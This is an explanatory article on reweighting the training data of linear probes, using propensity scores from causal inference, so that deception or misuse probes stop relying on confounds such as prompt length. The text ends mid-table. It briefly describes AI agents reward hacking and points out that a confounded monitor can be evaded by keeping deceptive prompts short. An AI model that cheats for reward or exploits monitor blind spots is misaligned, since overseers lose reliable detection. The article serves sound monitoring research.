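# Inverse probability weighting for linear probes: balancing concept labels against confounds in model activations

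## Linear probes and the problem of a correlated confound

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Researchers train probes to detect deception, misuse or cheating in language models, and Google already runs misuse probes on its users' traffic. But training examples usually differ in more than one respect. If the deceptive prompts in a training set are also the long ones, a probe may learn to respond to length, and nobody will notice until short deceptive prompts turn up. Epidemiologists have the same problem when the patients who took a drug are also the older ones. One standard remedy is inverse probability weighting, which gives each patient more weight the less likely their treatment was, given their age. For a probe, the method would leave the network and the prompts unchanged and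 adjust only how much each prompt counts in the fit.

### What a probe computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe activations as rich in information about a model's computations but opaque to human readers because they are lists of raw numbers.

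Each token in a prompt has its own activation vector, so a probe builder must first reduce these to one vector. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares taking the last token's vector, averaging over the tokens, and learning a weighted average in training. The choice affects performance, but confounds cause the same problem under each option, and one vector $x$ per prompt is enough to explain it.

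The *concept* is the property the probe should detect, and the *concept label* $Z$ records it, with $Z = 1$ for a deceptive prompt and $Z = 0$ for an honest one. A linear probe learns a single direction $w$, a vector with as many entries as the activation $x$. Its score for a prompt is the dot product $w \cdot x$, which is the sum of each number in $x$ multiplied by the matching number in $w$. The probe classifies a prompt as having the concept if the score is above a threshold. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the score, which is computed for a single prompt, from the probe's accuracy, which is computed over a whole dataset. A probe can have high accuracy and still give systematically wrong scores to one kind of prompt.

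Much of the appeal of linear probes is that the model computes its activations anyway, so a monitor built on them adds little more than a dot product. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The best of them performed about as well as a second language model prompted to do the same job, using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, though these probes were more elaborate than a plain linear probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a linear probe on the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The probe performed nearly as well as separate classifiers fine-tuned to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

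Other probes target the model's own behavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a task's reward by cheating. Goodfire found the probe direction using simple synthetic code examples, then looked at which internet texts activated it most strongly to check that it represented a real concept and not a spurious correlation.

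That check matters for scientific uses of probes too. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that high accuracy shows only that a classifier can decode the property from the activations, not that the model uses it. The probe may have found something that merely correlates with the property. Their example is word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

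### Two families of fit

There are two common ways to choose $w$. A *mean-difference probe* takes the average activation of the prompts with the concept and subtracts the average of those without it:

$$w = \bar{x}_{Z=1} - \bar{x}_{Z=0}.$$

A difference-of-means probe requires no optimisation. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built one to tell test prompts from real use in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They subtracted the mean activation for deployment contexts from the mean for testing contexts. To classify a new prompt, they took the dot product of this difference with each token's activation, averaged over the tokens and applied a threshold.

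A *discriminative probe* is fitted to separate the classes. Logistic regression, the usual choice, turns the score into a probability $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the mean difference and corrects it for the spread of activations around their class means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the mean difference depends only on the two class means, whereas logistic regression uses every training activation and can find a direction that separates the classes better.

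However, a probe that separates the classes better can still miss the concept's direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which proposed the mean difference as an alternative to logistic regression, gives a simple example. Suppose truth lies along one direction in activation space, and a feature that varies independently of whether a statement is true lies along a second direction, not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression can classify better by tilting away from the second direction, but it then misses the truth direction, which the mean difference finds.

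That result depends on the independence assumption. If the other feature occurs more often among true statements than among false ones, the two class means also differ in that feature, and a mean-difference probe, which only subtracts one mean from the other, cannot remove it.

### What a confound is, and why test accuracy misses it

A *confound*, written $C$, is another property of the input that affects the activations and is correlated with the concept label in the training data. Both conditions are necessary. If a property affects the activations but is equally common under both labels, its effect cancels out of the mean difference, and a probe cannot detect a property that does not affect the activations.

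Confounds of this kind are common. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades queries from hospital patients, gives the example of questions about liver metastases and parking, which separate so easily that a probe can predict the grade from the topic. If the graded classes contain different mixtures of topics, their mean difference may also reflect topic. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines probes meant to reveal whether a model saw a given text in training. Several standard datasets for that task put older texts in one class and newer texts in the other, and a classifier with no access to the model can tell them apart by topic and style.

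The usual safeguard in machine learning is to measure accuracy on a held-out test set of examples not used in training. This catches a probe that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a confound, because examples from the same pool carry the same association. If length or topic helped the probe in training, it helps again in testing. Bajwa and Poesio therefore base their conclusions on data from other sources.

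In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used ResNet50, an image-recognition network, to measure how well a probe can detect a concept from its correlates alone. They trained an ordinary logistic-regression probe for a concept such as *horse*, collected images without a horse that the probe wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples, so the second probe never trained on a horse. Over 148 concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the original concept, against 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62 (the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles). Some of this similarity may come from features of the concept itself, since an animal that a probe mistakes for a horse presumably shares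 much of a horse's shape. But because probes trained without examples of the concept reach 74%, an accuracy of 81% is weak evidence that a probe detects the concept rather than its correlates.

Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the suspected confound helps a little. Nguyen and colleagues did this for prompt length. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for length alone. Length therefore cannot fully explain the probe's performance, but another confound could. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found that probes trained for the same purpose on another model mostly tracked the format of benchmark questions.

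### An example with 1,000 prompts

A training set might contain 1,000 prompts, half of them deceptive and half honest. The confound is prompt length, with $C = 1$ for a long prompt and $C = 0$ for a short one. Perhaps the deceptive prompts come mostly from elaborate role-play scenarios and the honest ones mostly from simple factual questions. Each combination of concept label and confound value is a *cell*, and the four cells differ greatly in size.

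Suppose the activations follow a simple rule:

$$x = Z\,u + 3\,C\,v + \text{noise}.$$

Here $u$ is the *concept direction*, in which activations move when only the concept changes, and $v$ is the *confound direction*, in which they move when only the confound changes. The two are orthogonal unit vectors. The noise has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Length moves the activation three times as far as deception does, which is plausible for a surface property.

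| Cell | Prompts | Mean activation | Mean score with $w = u + 1.8v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and long | 400 | $u + 3v$ | 6.4 |
| Deceptive and short | 100 | $u$ | 1.0 |
| Honest and long | 100 | $3v$ | 5.4 |
| Honest and short | 400 | $0$ | 0 |

The direction in the last column is the one a mean-difference probe learns from these prompts, apart from sampling error. All 500 deceptive prompts contribute $u$, and 400 of them, or 80%, also contribute $3v$, so their mean is $u + 2.4v$. Among the 500 honest prompts only 20% are long, which puts their mean at $0.6v$. Subtracting gives

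$$w = (u + 2.4v) - 0.6v = u + 1.8v.$$

The unwanted part, $1.8v$, is the strength of the confound (3) times the difference in how often it occurs under the two labels ($0.8 - 0.2$). If either factor were zero, the probe would recover $u$ exactly. Here the cosine between $w$ and $u$ is $1/\sqrt{1 + 1.8^2} \approx 0.49$, an angle of about 61 degrees, so the learned direction is closer to the length direction than to the deception direction.

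Changing an honest prompt to a deceptive one of the same length raises the probe's score by 1 on average, while changing a short prompt to a long one raises it by 5.4, so long honest prompts score far above short deceptive ones. The 5.4 is the probe's *confound sensitivity*, the change in score when the confound changes and the concept stays fixed.

Would a test set give the problem away? Assume that the noise is Gaussian and put each probe's threshold halfway between its average scores for the two classes in training. Then compare the learned direction with a probe that reads nothing but length and with one that reads nothing but deception:

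| Direction | Accuracy, same mix of cells as in training | Accuracy, four cells of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| $u + 1.8v$ (mean difference) | 78% | 54% |
| $v$ (length only) | 76% | 50% |
| $u$ (deception only) | 69% | 69% |

On a test set with the same association between deception and length, the probe that reads the concept has the lowest accuracy, so selecting probes by held-out accuracy would discard it. The accuracies in the second column show that the other two probes rely on length, but measuring them requires a test set in which deception and length are uncorrelated.

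Leaving the probe unchanged makes sense only if deceptive prompts keep arriving in the training proportions, in which case using length improves its performance by nine percentage points here. A monitor's operator seldom controls those proportions. With the threshold above, the mean-difference probe misses 86% of short deceptive prompts, so someone could usually evade it by keeping the prompt short. It also flags 86% of long honest prompts.

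The 1,000 prompts still contain enough information to find $u$. Among the short prompts, the deceptive mean minus the honest mean is $u$, and among the long prompts it is $(u + 3v) - 3v$, which is also $u$. The error arises only because the class means combine short and long prompts in different proportions, 400 to 100 in one class and 100 to 400 in the other. These proportions come from how the data was collected, and weights can change them without new prompts. Can reweighting the same prompts recover $u$, and can it also do so for a discriminative probe, even one that already labels every training prompt correctly?

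## Propensity scores and inverse probability weights

Survey researchers have long reweighted lopsided samples. Suppose a region has 9,000 urban households and 1,000 rural ones, and a survey selects one urban household in 100 but one rural household in 10, to get enough rural answers. It reaches about 90 urban and 100 rural households, so a plain average of their incomes treats the region as more than half rural. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a general method for correcting unequal selection probabilities, which divides each answer by the probability of selecting the household that gave it. Each urban household then counts as 100 households and each rural one as 10, so the weighted sample represents about 9,000 urban households and 1,000 rural ones.

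The same division works for any set of selection probabilities, provided that none is zero. Let $S_i$ be 1 if the survey selects household $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability that it does. The household counts as $S_i/\pi_i$ in the weighted sample, which has expected value $\pi_i/\pi_i = 1$, so every household in the region counts once on average.

In a single survey, the weights can still add up to the wrong population size. If the survey reaches 100 urban households instead of 90, the weights add up to 11,000 in a region of 10,000, and the estimate of average income is 10% too high even if every household earns the same. *Worth Weighting?* (2017), on the use of weights in survey experiments, attributes much of the estimator's variability to this problem. The usual fix, from the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, is to divide by the sum of the sample's weights instead of the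 known population size. This adds a slight bias, which shrinks as the sample grows, but often lowers the overall error.

### From surveys to treatments

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, start from a similar gap in medical data. Each patient has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it, but only one can be observed because each patient is either treated or not. $Y(1)$ is therefore observed only for the treated patients, who are an unrepresentative sample of all patients if, for example, doctors prefer to treat older people.

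Write $Z = 1$ for a treated patient, $Z = 0$ for an untreated one, and $C$ for the *covariates*, the characteristics on record before treatment, such as age. The *propensity score* is the probability of treatment given the covariates:

$$e(C) = P(Z = 1 \mid C).$$

The propensity score corresponds to the selection probability in a survey, except that survey designers choose their probabilities, while a researcher with hospital records has to estimate them.

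Rosenbaum and Rubin's central result, the balancing theorem, is that treatment and covariates are independent among patients with the same propensity score. The proof takes two lines. For a patient whose covariates are known, the score adds no information, so

$$P(Z = 1 \mid C, e(C)) = P(Z = 1 \mid C) = e(C).$$

For a patient of whom only the score is known, the probability of treatment is an average over everyone who shares that score:

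$$P(Z = 1 \mid e(C)) = E[\,P(Z=1 \mid C) \mid e(C)\,] = E[\,e(C) \mid e(C)\,] = e(C).$$

The two probabilities are equal, so once the score is known, the covariates say nothing more about who got the treatment.

This allows a single number to replace a long list of covariates. Twenty yes-or-no covariates divide patients into more than a million groups, most of which will lack either treated or untreated members. Rosenbaum and Rubin had 74 covariates for 1,515 heart patients, who had either bypass surgery or drug therapy. They sorted the patients by estimated propensity score into five groups of 303. The median F statistic for the difference between surgical and drug patients on a covariate was 10.9 before the sorting and 0.2 within the groups, which is closer agreement than we would expect from random assignment.

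### Why weighting makes treatment and covariates independent

Rosenbaum and Rubin used the score to match and group patients. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits a 1987 paper by Rosenbaum with using Horvitz and Thompson's weights in observational studies. The plain weight for a patient with treatment $z$ and covariates $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{P(Z = z \mid C = c)},$$

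which is $1/e(c)$ for treated patients and $1/(1-e(c))$ for untreated ones. The *stabilised weight* has the overall frequency of the treatment on top:

$$w(z,c) = \frac{P(Z = z)}{P(Z = z \mid C = c)}.$$

To find what the weighted sample looks like, multiply the share of patients in each combination of $z$ and $c$ by their weight:

$$P(z, c)\,w(z,c) = P(c)\,P(z \mid c)\,\frac{P(z)}{P(z \mid c)} = P(z)\,P(c).$$

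The result is a product of one factor for the treatment and one for the covariates, so the two are independent. The frequencies of each treatment and each covariate value don't change. Naimi et al. (2014) describe the weighted data as a "pseudo-population" in which treatment is independent of the measured confounders.

The same formula arises in machine learning from importance weighting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) reviews methods for training on one distribution when another is of interest, which weight each example by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. If the target keeps the frequencies of $Z$ and $C$ but makes them independent, that ratio is $P(z)P(c)/P(z,c)$, which is the stabilised weight. The average weighted loss on the training data then has the same expected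 value as the average unweighted loss on data from the target.

Plain weights also produce independence, but they make each treatment group count as much as the whole original sample. If 10% of patients had the treatment, they would make up half of the weighted sample, whereas stabilised weights keep them at 10%. The choice does not affect a comparison of two group averages if each group's weighted total is divided by its own sum of weights, because the extra factor is constant within a group and cancels. It can affect the result when a single model is fitted to both groups.

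### The 1,000 prompts, weighted

The proof of independence doesn't involve an outcome and holds for any label and covariate, so it applies to the 1,000 prompts, with $Z$ as the deception label and $C$ as length. Deceptive prompts make up 400 of the 500 long prompts and 100 of the 500 short ones, so the propensity scores are 0.8 for long prompts and 0.2 for short ones. Half of all prompts are deceptive, so the numerator of every stabilised weight is 0.5.

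| Cell | Prompts | Probability of this label at this length | Plain weight | Stabilised weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and long | 400 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Deceptive and short | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Honest and long | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Honest and short | 400 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 250 |

Every cell now counts as 250 prompts, and half of each class is long. The weights still add up to 1,000, but the sample has become less informative, since half of its weight rests on only 200 prompts. The *effective sample size* measures the loss. If the values being averaged are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance

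$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With equal weights, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of examples. Here it is

$$\frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}562.5} = 640.$$

The weighted sample is about as precise as 640 equally weighted prompts, and standard errors grow by a quarter. A labelling mistake in a small cell also has four times the effect of one in a large cell.

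### What a causal conclusion requires

Independence between $Z$ and $C$ in the weighted sample requires only correct probabilities, none of them zero. A claim that the treatment *causes* a difference in outcomes requires more, and the derivation shows where. For the average outcome if everyone had the treatment,

$$E\left[\frac{Z\,Y}{e(C)}\right] = E\left[\frac{Z\,Y(1)}{e(C)}\right] = E\left[\frac{e(C)\,E[Y(1) \mid C]}{e(C)}\right] = E[Y(1)].$$

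The first step replaces the observed outcome $Y$ with $Y(1)$. This assumes *consistency*, meaning that a treated patient's observed outcome equals that patient's potential outcome under treatment. Rosenbaum and Rubin assume that each patient has a single potential outcome for each treatment. This assumption would fail if, for example, patients competed for the same resources, so that one patient's treatment affected another's recovery.

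The second step splits the average of $Z\,Y(1)$ into two factors. This is valid if treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among patients with the same covariates, an assumption called *no unmeasured confounding*. Im and Cho (2023), in *Active & Passive Causal Inference*, point out that the data cannot confirm this assumption, because nobody can list every possible confounder. A sensitivity analysis can still show how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Dividing by $e(C)$ requires *positivity*, the assumption that both treatments are possible at every value of the covariates. Im and Cho describe these two assumptions as in tension, because recording more covariates leaves fewer confounders unmeasured but makes it more likely that some kind of patient always gets the same treatment.

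*A First Course in Causal Inference* reprints the heart patients' outcomes, so the whole calculation can be shown on real data. In the group with the lowest propensity scores, 26 of 303 patients had surgery, so each counts as about 11.7 patients. In the highest group 234 did, so each counts as 1.3. Without weights, 70% of surgical patients and 36% of drug patients improved, a difference of 34 percentage points. With weights, the rates are 67% and 36%, a difference of 31 points. The correction is small, even though the surgical and drug patients had differed widely on dozens of covariates, because improvement rates varied little across propensity groups.

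### Estimating the propensity score

When the covariates take only a few values, we can estimate the score by counting, as with the prompts. Weights based on these estimates can balance the sample better than weights based on the true probabilities. Suppose the process that generated the prompts made long ones deceptive with probability 0.78, and by chance 400 out of 500 long prompts were deceptive. Weights based on 0.8 balance this sample exactly, while weights based on 0.78 leave the chance imbalance in place. Statisticians have found more generally that estimated scores tend to give more precise results than true ones.

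With many covariates, or continuous ones, the cells contain too few observations to estimate the propensity score by counting, so a model has to estimate it. Researchers most often use logistic regression, according to *A primer on using balancing weights to estimate inverse probability weights* (Thelen, Miano and Keele, 2025). The method is the same as for a probe, but the inputs are the covariates. The log-odds of treatment, $\log\frac{e(C)}{1 - e(C)}$, are a linear function of the covariates in this model.

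The propensity model can be wrong. Suppose that length is now a continuous measurement $\ell$, normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes. The standard deviation is 1 for deceptive prompts and 2 for honest ones, so honest prompts are more often very short or very long. With equal class sizes, Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of deception as the log of the ratio of the two densities, $\log 2 - \tfrac{3}{8}\ell^2$. A logistic regression on $\ell$ alone cannot represent the quadratic term. By symmetry its best slope is zero, so it assigns every prompt a propensity of 0.5 and a weight of 1, which leaves the data unchanged. Adding $\ell^2$ as a second covariate solves the problem. *Robust Estimation of Inverse Probability Weights for Marginal Structural Models* (Imai and Ratkovic, 2015) cites earlier studies in which estimates for treatments that change over time were highly sensitive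 to errors in the treatment model.

After fitting the model, researchers therefore check whether the weighted groups really are alike. The common measure is the *standardised mean difference*,

$$d = \frac{|\bar{c}_1 - \bar{c}_0|}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}},$$

where $\bar{c}_1$ and $\bar{c}_0$ are the weighted means of a covariate in the two groups and $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ its variances. *Framework for identifying drug repurposing candidates from observational healthcare data* counts groups as balanced if $d$ is at most 0.2 for every major confounder. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the share of long prompts is 0.8 in one class and 0.2 in the other, each with a variance of 0.16, so $d = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ before weighting. Afterwards it is 0.

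A check on means alone can miss a serious imbalance. In the example with unequal spreads, $d$ for $\ell$ is 0 even though the weights did nothing to balance the groups. For $\ell^2$ it is about 0.73, which reveals the imbalance. Correct weights balance every function of the covariates, so squares and products are worth checking too. These checks don't use the outcome. In a retrospective on their 1983 paper, Rosenbaum and Rubin stress that the propensity score also leaves outcomes out, unlike some other summaries of the covariates. A researcher can therefore revise the model until the groups balance without seeing how each revision changes the final answer.

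Stabilised weights should average close to 1, and a few very large weights are a warning sign because the result then depends on a handful of examples. One response is *truncation*, which caps the weights or keeps the estimated scores within limits such as 0.1 and 0.9. This makes estimates steadier but leaves some of the association in place. In *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, a 2026 study of hospital tests, weighting raised the estimated positivity rate for one blood marker from 8.0% to 11.1%, with an effective sample size of 1,363 out of 4,608 and a largest weight of 35.7. Capping the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles brought the estimate back to 8.6%, so about four fifths of the correction had come from the most extreme weights. A gentler option in Kimura and Hino's survey is to raise all weights to a power between 0 and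 1. With a power of one half, the cells of 400 and 100 prompts would count as about 316 and 158, which cuts the ratio from 4:1 to 2:1.

Normalising the weights often helps more than capping them. In *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Ding estimates how a school meal programme affects children's body mass index. Plain Horvitz-Thompson weighting gives an implausible drop of 1.5 points. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as Hájek proposed, reduces the estimated drop to 0.16 points, well within the margin of error.

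### Solving for balance directly

Fitting a propensity model, checking balance and refitting can go on for a long time. Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, object that the cycle has no guarantee of ever reaching a satisfactory solution. *Entropy balancing*, which the political scientist Jens Hainmueller proposed, makes balance a condition that the weights must meet from the start. In its original form it leaves the treated group alone and looks for positive weights on the untreated group that add up to 1 and satisfy

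$$\sum_{i:\,Z_i=0} w_i\,c_j(C_i) = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,Z_i=1} c_j(C_i) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of treated units, and the functions $c_j$ are the features to balance, such as length and its square. Many sets of weights may meet these conditions, and entropy balancing picks the most even one by minimising $\sum_i w_i \log w_i$.

To match the honest prompts to the deceptive ones in this way, the long ones must make up 80% of the weight. Each of the 100 long honest prompts gets a weight of 0.008 and each of the 400 short ones 0.0005, a ratio of 16 to 1. The odds of deception are 4 for a long prompt and 1/4 for a short one, which is also a ratio of 16. The agreement is no accident. Zhao and Percival show that the solution always has the form

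$$w_i \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j \theta_j\,c_j(C_i)\Big),$$

which is the odds of treatment in a logistic propensity model. Entropy balancing therefore fits a logistic model too, but chooses the coefficients $\theta_j$ to balance the sample instead of to predict the treatment. Applied to each class in turn, with the whole sample's average length as the target, it reproduces the stabilised weights in the table, up to a constant factor.

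It also works if the average untreated outcome is a linear function of the features $c_j$, even if the logistic model is wrong, because two groups with equal feature averages then have equal expected untreated outcomes. The paper's title calls the method "doubly robust" because either condition is enough to make the estimate converge to the right answer as the sample grows.

The method balances only the features on its list. If the list contains $\ell$ but not $\ell^2$, equal means satisfy the conditions, and any difference in spread remains. Sometimes no solution exists. If every honest prompt were short, no positive weights could raise their average length enough, and the optimiser would fail instead of returning a few enormous weights. This helps the user because the failure is hard to overlook.

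### The augmented estimator

One can also get double robustness by adding an explicit model of the outcome. Let $m_1(C)$ be a prediction of the outcome under treatment, from a regression on the treated patients, and let $\hat{e}(C)$ be the estimated propensity score. The *augmented estimator* of the average outcome under treatment is

$$\hat{\mu}_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\,m_1(C_i) + \frac{Z_i\,\big(Y_i - m_1(C_i)\big)}{\hat{e}(C_i)}\right].$$

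Augmented inverse probability weighting predicts every patient's outcome under treatment, then uses the treated patients, whose real outcomes are known, to estimate the average prediction error. The weights apply only to these errors, which usually vary less than the outcomes, so large weights do less harm. The same calculation, using the untreated patients' real outcomes, estimates the average outcome without treatment. The difference between the two averages estimates the treatment effect.

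In large samples, the remaining error of $\hat{\mu}_1$ is

$$E\left[\frac{e(C) - \hat{e}(C)}{\hat{e}(C)} \times \big(\mu_1(C) - m_1(C)\big)\right],$$

where $\mu_1(C)$ is the true average outcome under treatment for patients with covariates $C$. Because the two models' errors multiply, a perfect model of either kind makes the product zero. Two fairly good models also do well. If the propensity model is off by 10% everywhere and the outcome model by 0.5, the estimate is off by only 0.05.

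*A First Course in Causal Inference* tests this on 500 simulated datasets of 500 units each, with and without mistakes in the models. The table gives the average error of the estimated effect.

| Which models are correct | Outcome regression | Weighting (normalised) | Augmented estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Only the outcome model | 0.00 | −0.75 | −0.01 |
| Only the propensity model | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
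| Neither | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.16 |

The second row is the best argument for augmentation, because weighting alone gives a badly wrong estimate there. Augmentation also reduces the standard error from 0.26 to 0.13 when both models are correct. But when both models are wrong, the augmented estimator does worst of the three, since multiplying two large errors can produce a larger one. It also doesn't help with an unrecorded confounder, which is missing from both models.

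### Several classes and continuous confounds

The proof of independence also holds when $Z$ has more than two values. With several classes, such as honest, evasive and deceptive, each example's weight is still the overall frequency of its class divided by the probability of that class given the example's covariates. *Causal inference in network experiments* (2023) defines the weighted estimator for any number of treatment levels. A multinomial logistic regression, which predicts several classes at once, can estimate the probabilities. Positivity is harder to satisfy with more classes, because every class must be possible at every value of the covariates.

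Several confounds, such as length and topic, need a joint model. The denominator of each weight should be the probability of the label given length and topic together. Multiplying separate weights for length and topic overcorrects when the two are related. If they coincide, the product squares each weight. The deceptive prompts would then count as 156 long and 625 short, and the association would reverse.

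The formula is the same for a continuous confound such as length, because the label still has a probability at each exact length. But every prompt may have a different length, so the propensity model has to interpolate. Im and Cho warn that extrapolating beyond the lengths at which both labels occur is much riskier. Sorting prompts into bins avoids a parametric model but leaves differences inside each bin. If "long" covers everything above 200 words, the deceptive prompts in that bin may still be longer than the honest ones. William Cochran had reported that five groups are enough to remove at least 90% of the bias for many continuous distributions, and Rosenbaum and Rubin relied on his work when they chose five groups for the heart patients.

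If the label is continuous, such as a severity rating, probability densities replace the probabilities, and the weight is the overall density of the rating divided by its density given the covariates. *The roll-out of a health insurance program and its impact* uses such weights for the gradual spread of Seguro Popular, a Mexican insurance scheme, and reports that the weights average close to 1 in each year.

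## What plays the part of treatment, outcome and covariate

The weights balanced the 1,000 prompts by label and length without using their activations. To say what a weighted probe estimates, we also need an outcome, and for a probe the outcome is the activation:

| Role | Heart patients | Probe training |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment ($Z$) | Surgery or drugs | Concept label, deceptive or honest |
| Outcome | Improvement | Activation vector $x$ |
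| Covariate ($C$) | Age and other facts from before treatment | Confound, such as prompt length |

A medical study estimates a treatment's effect on an outcome. A probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the concept label (the treatment) from the activations (the outcome), like a doctor trying to infer from patients' recoveries which of them had surgery.

Other researchers have treated concepts in a text as causes. *CausaLM* (2020) draws a diagram in which concepts generate a text and the text generates a language model's representation of it. *CEBaB* (2022) defines the individual causal concept effect as the change in a network's output when one concept changes and the rest of the situation behind the text stays the same. Averaging these individual effects over a dataset gives the average effect. Both effects can also be defined for activations at an inner layer instead of the output.

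### Predicting a cause from its effect

Brain researchers also predict in both directions. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes *encoding models*, which predict brain activity from the experimental condition, from *decoding models*, which predict the condition from brain activity. A difference between class means is an encoding model, while a support vector machine is a decoding model. By this definition, a mean-difference probe is an encoding model, although people use it for decoding.

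If an experimenter assigns a stimulus at random before measuring the brain, any difference in a signal between conditions is an effect of the stimulus. A large weight in a decoder doesn't show that the stimulus affects the signal. Suppose the stimulus changes signal A, and signal B, which the stimulus does not affect, also changes A. A decoder does better if it uses B too, because it can then subtract B's influence from A. *The Geometry of Truth* described the same behaviour in logistic regression, which finds a direction that tilts away from a feature unrelated to truth. If the stimulus instead changes B only by changing A, B adds nothing once A is known, so a decoder can give B no weight even though the stimulus affects it.

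Concept labels are not randomly assigned in most probe datasets. Weighting is meant to correct for this, but it cannot make a label affect activations that came before it. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) computes mean differences between classes that depend on the model's own predicted labels, using activations from just before the prediction. Those activations help cause the label, so even after weighting, the mean difference describes the states that lead to each answer rather than an effect of the label. The same is true of a probe that reads the end of a prompt to predict whether the model is about to lie.

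### The weighted mean difference as a treatment effect

When the concept comes before the activation, let $x(1)$ be the activation the network would compute if a given prompt were deceptive, and $x(0)$ the activation if it were honest, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The average treatment effect is

$$\tau = E[\,x(1) - x(0)\,],$$

a vector with one entry for each number in the activation. Each entry is an ordinary outcome, so the derivation for patients applies to it, and one set of weights works for thousands of entries at once. The estimate is

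$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,Z_i=1} w_i\,x_i}{\sum_{i:\,Z_i=1} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{i:\,Z_i=0} w_i\,x_i}{\sum_{i:\,Z_i=0} w_i}.$$

This is Hájek's normalised estimator and also the direction of a mean-difference probe fitted to the weighted sample. In the example, half of each class is long after weighting, so the estimate is $(u + 1.5v) - 1.5v = u$.

The causal assumptions carry over with some changes. Prompts cannot interfere with each other, because the network processes each one separately. Consistency is less likely to hold. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026), a study of how properties of texts affect readers, assumes that the treatment has no hidden versions. But the label "deceptive" covers outright lies, half-truths and role-play, which may affect activations differently, in which case $\tau$ depends on their mixture in the dataset. No unmeasured confounding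 now means that deceptive and honest prompts of the same length do not differ in anything else that affects the activations.

Linn, Gaonkar and colleagues (2015), in *Addressing Confounding in Predictive Models with an Application to Neuroimaging*, extend the argument from means to whole distributions. They imagine two brain scans of each person, one with a disease and one without, and look for the boundary that best separates the two sets. Only one scan per person exists, but under consistency, positivity and no unmeasured confounding, the weighted scans of each group have the same distribution as the corresponding imagined set. A support vector machine trained on the weighted data therefore estimates this boundary, although the direction it learns need not be that of the average effect.

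### Two definitions of a confound

Linn and colleagues define a confound causally, as a variable that affects both the label and the image. Age, for example, affects both the risk of Alzheimer's disease and the structure of the brain. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) uses a predictive definition, in which a confound affects the image and its association with the target differs between the sample and the *population of interest*, the people the model will be used on.

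The two definitions recommend the same weights if the association exists only in the training data. Otherwise they can disagree:

| Association in training | Association in deployment | Causal definition | Predictive definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | Confound, so remove the association | Confound, so remove the association |
| Yes | The same | Confound, so remove the association | No confound, so leave the data alone |
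| None | Yes | No confound, so leave the data alone | Confound, so add the association |

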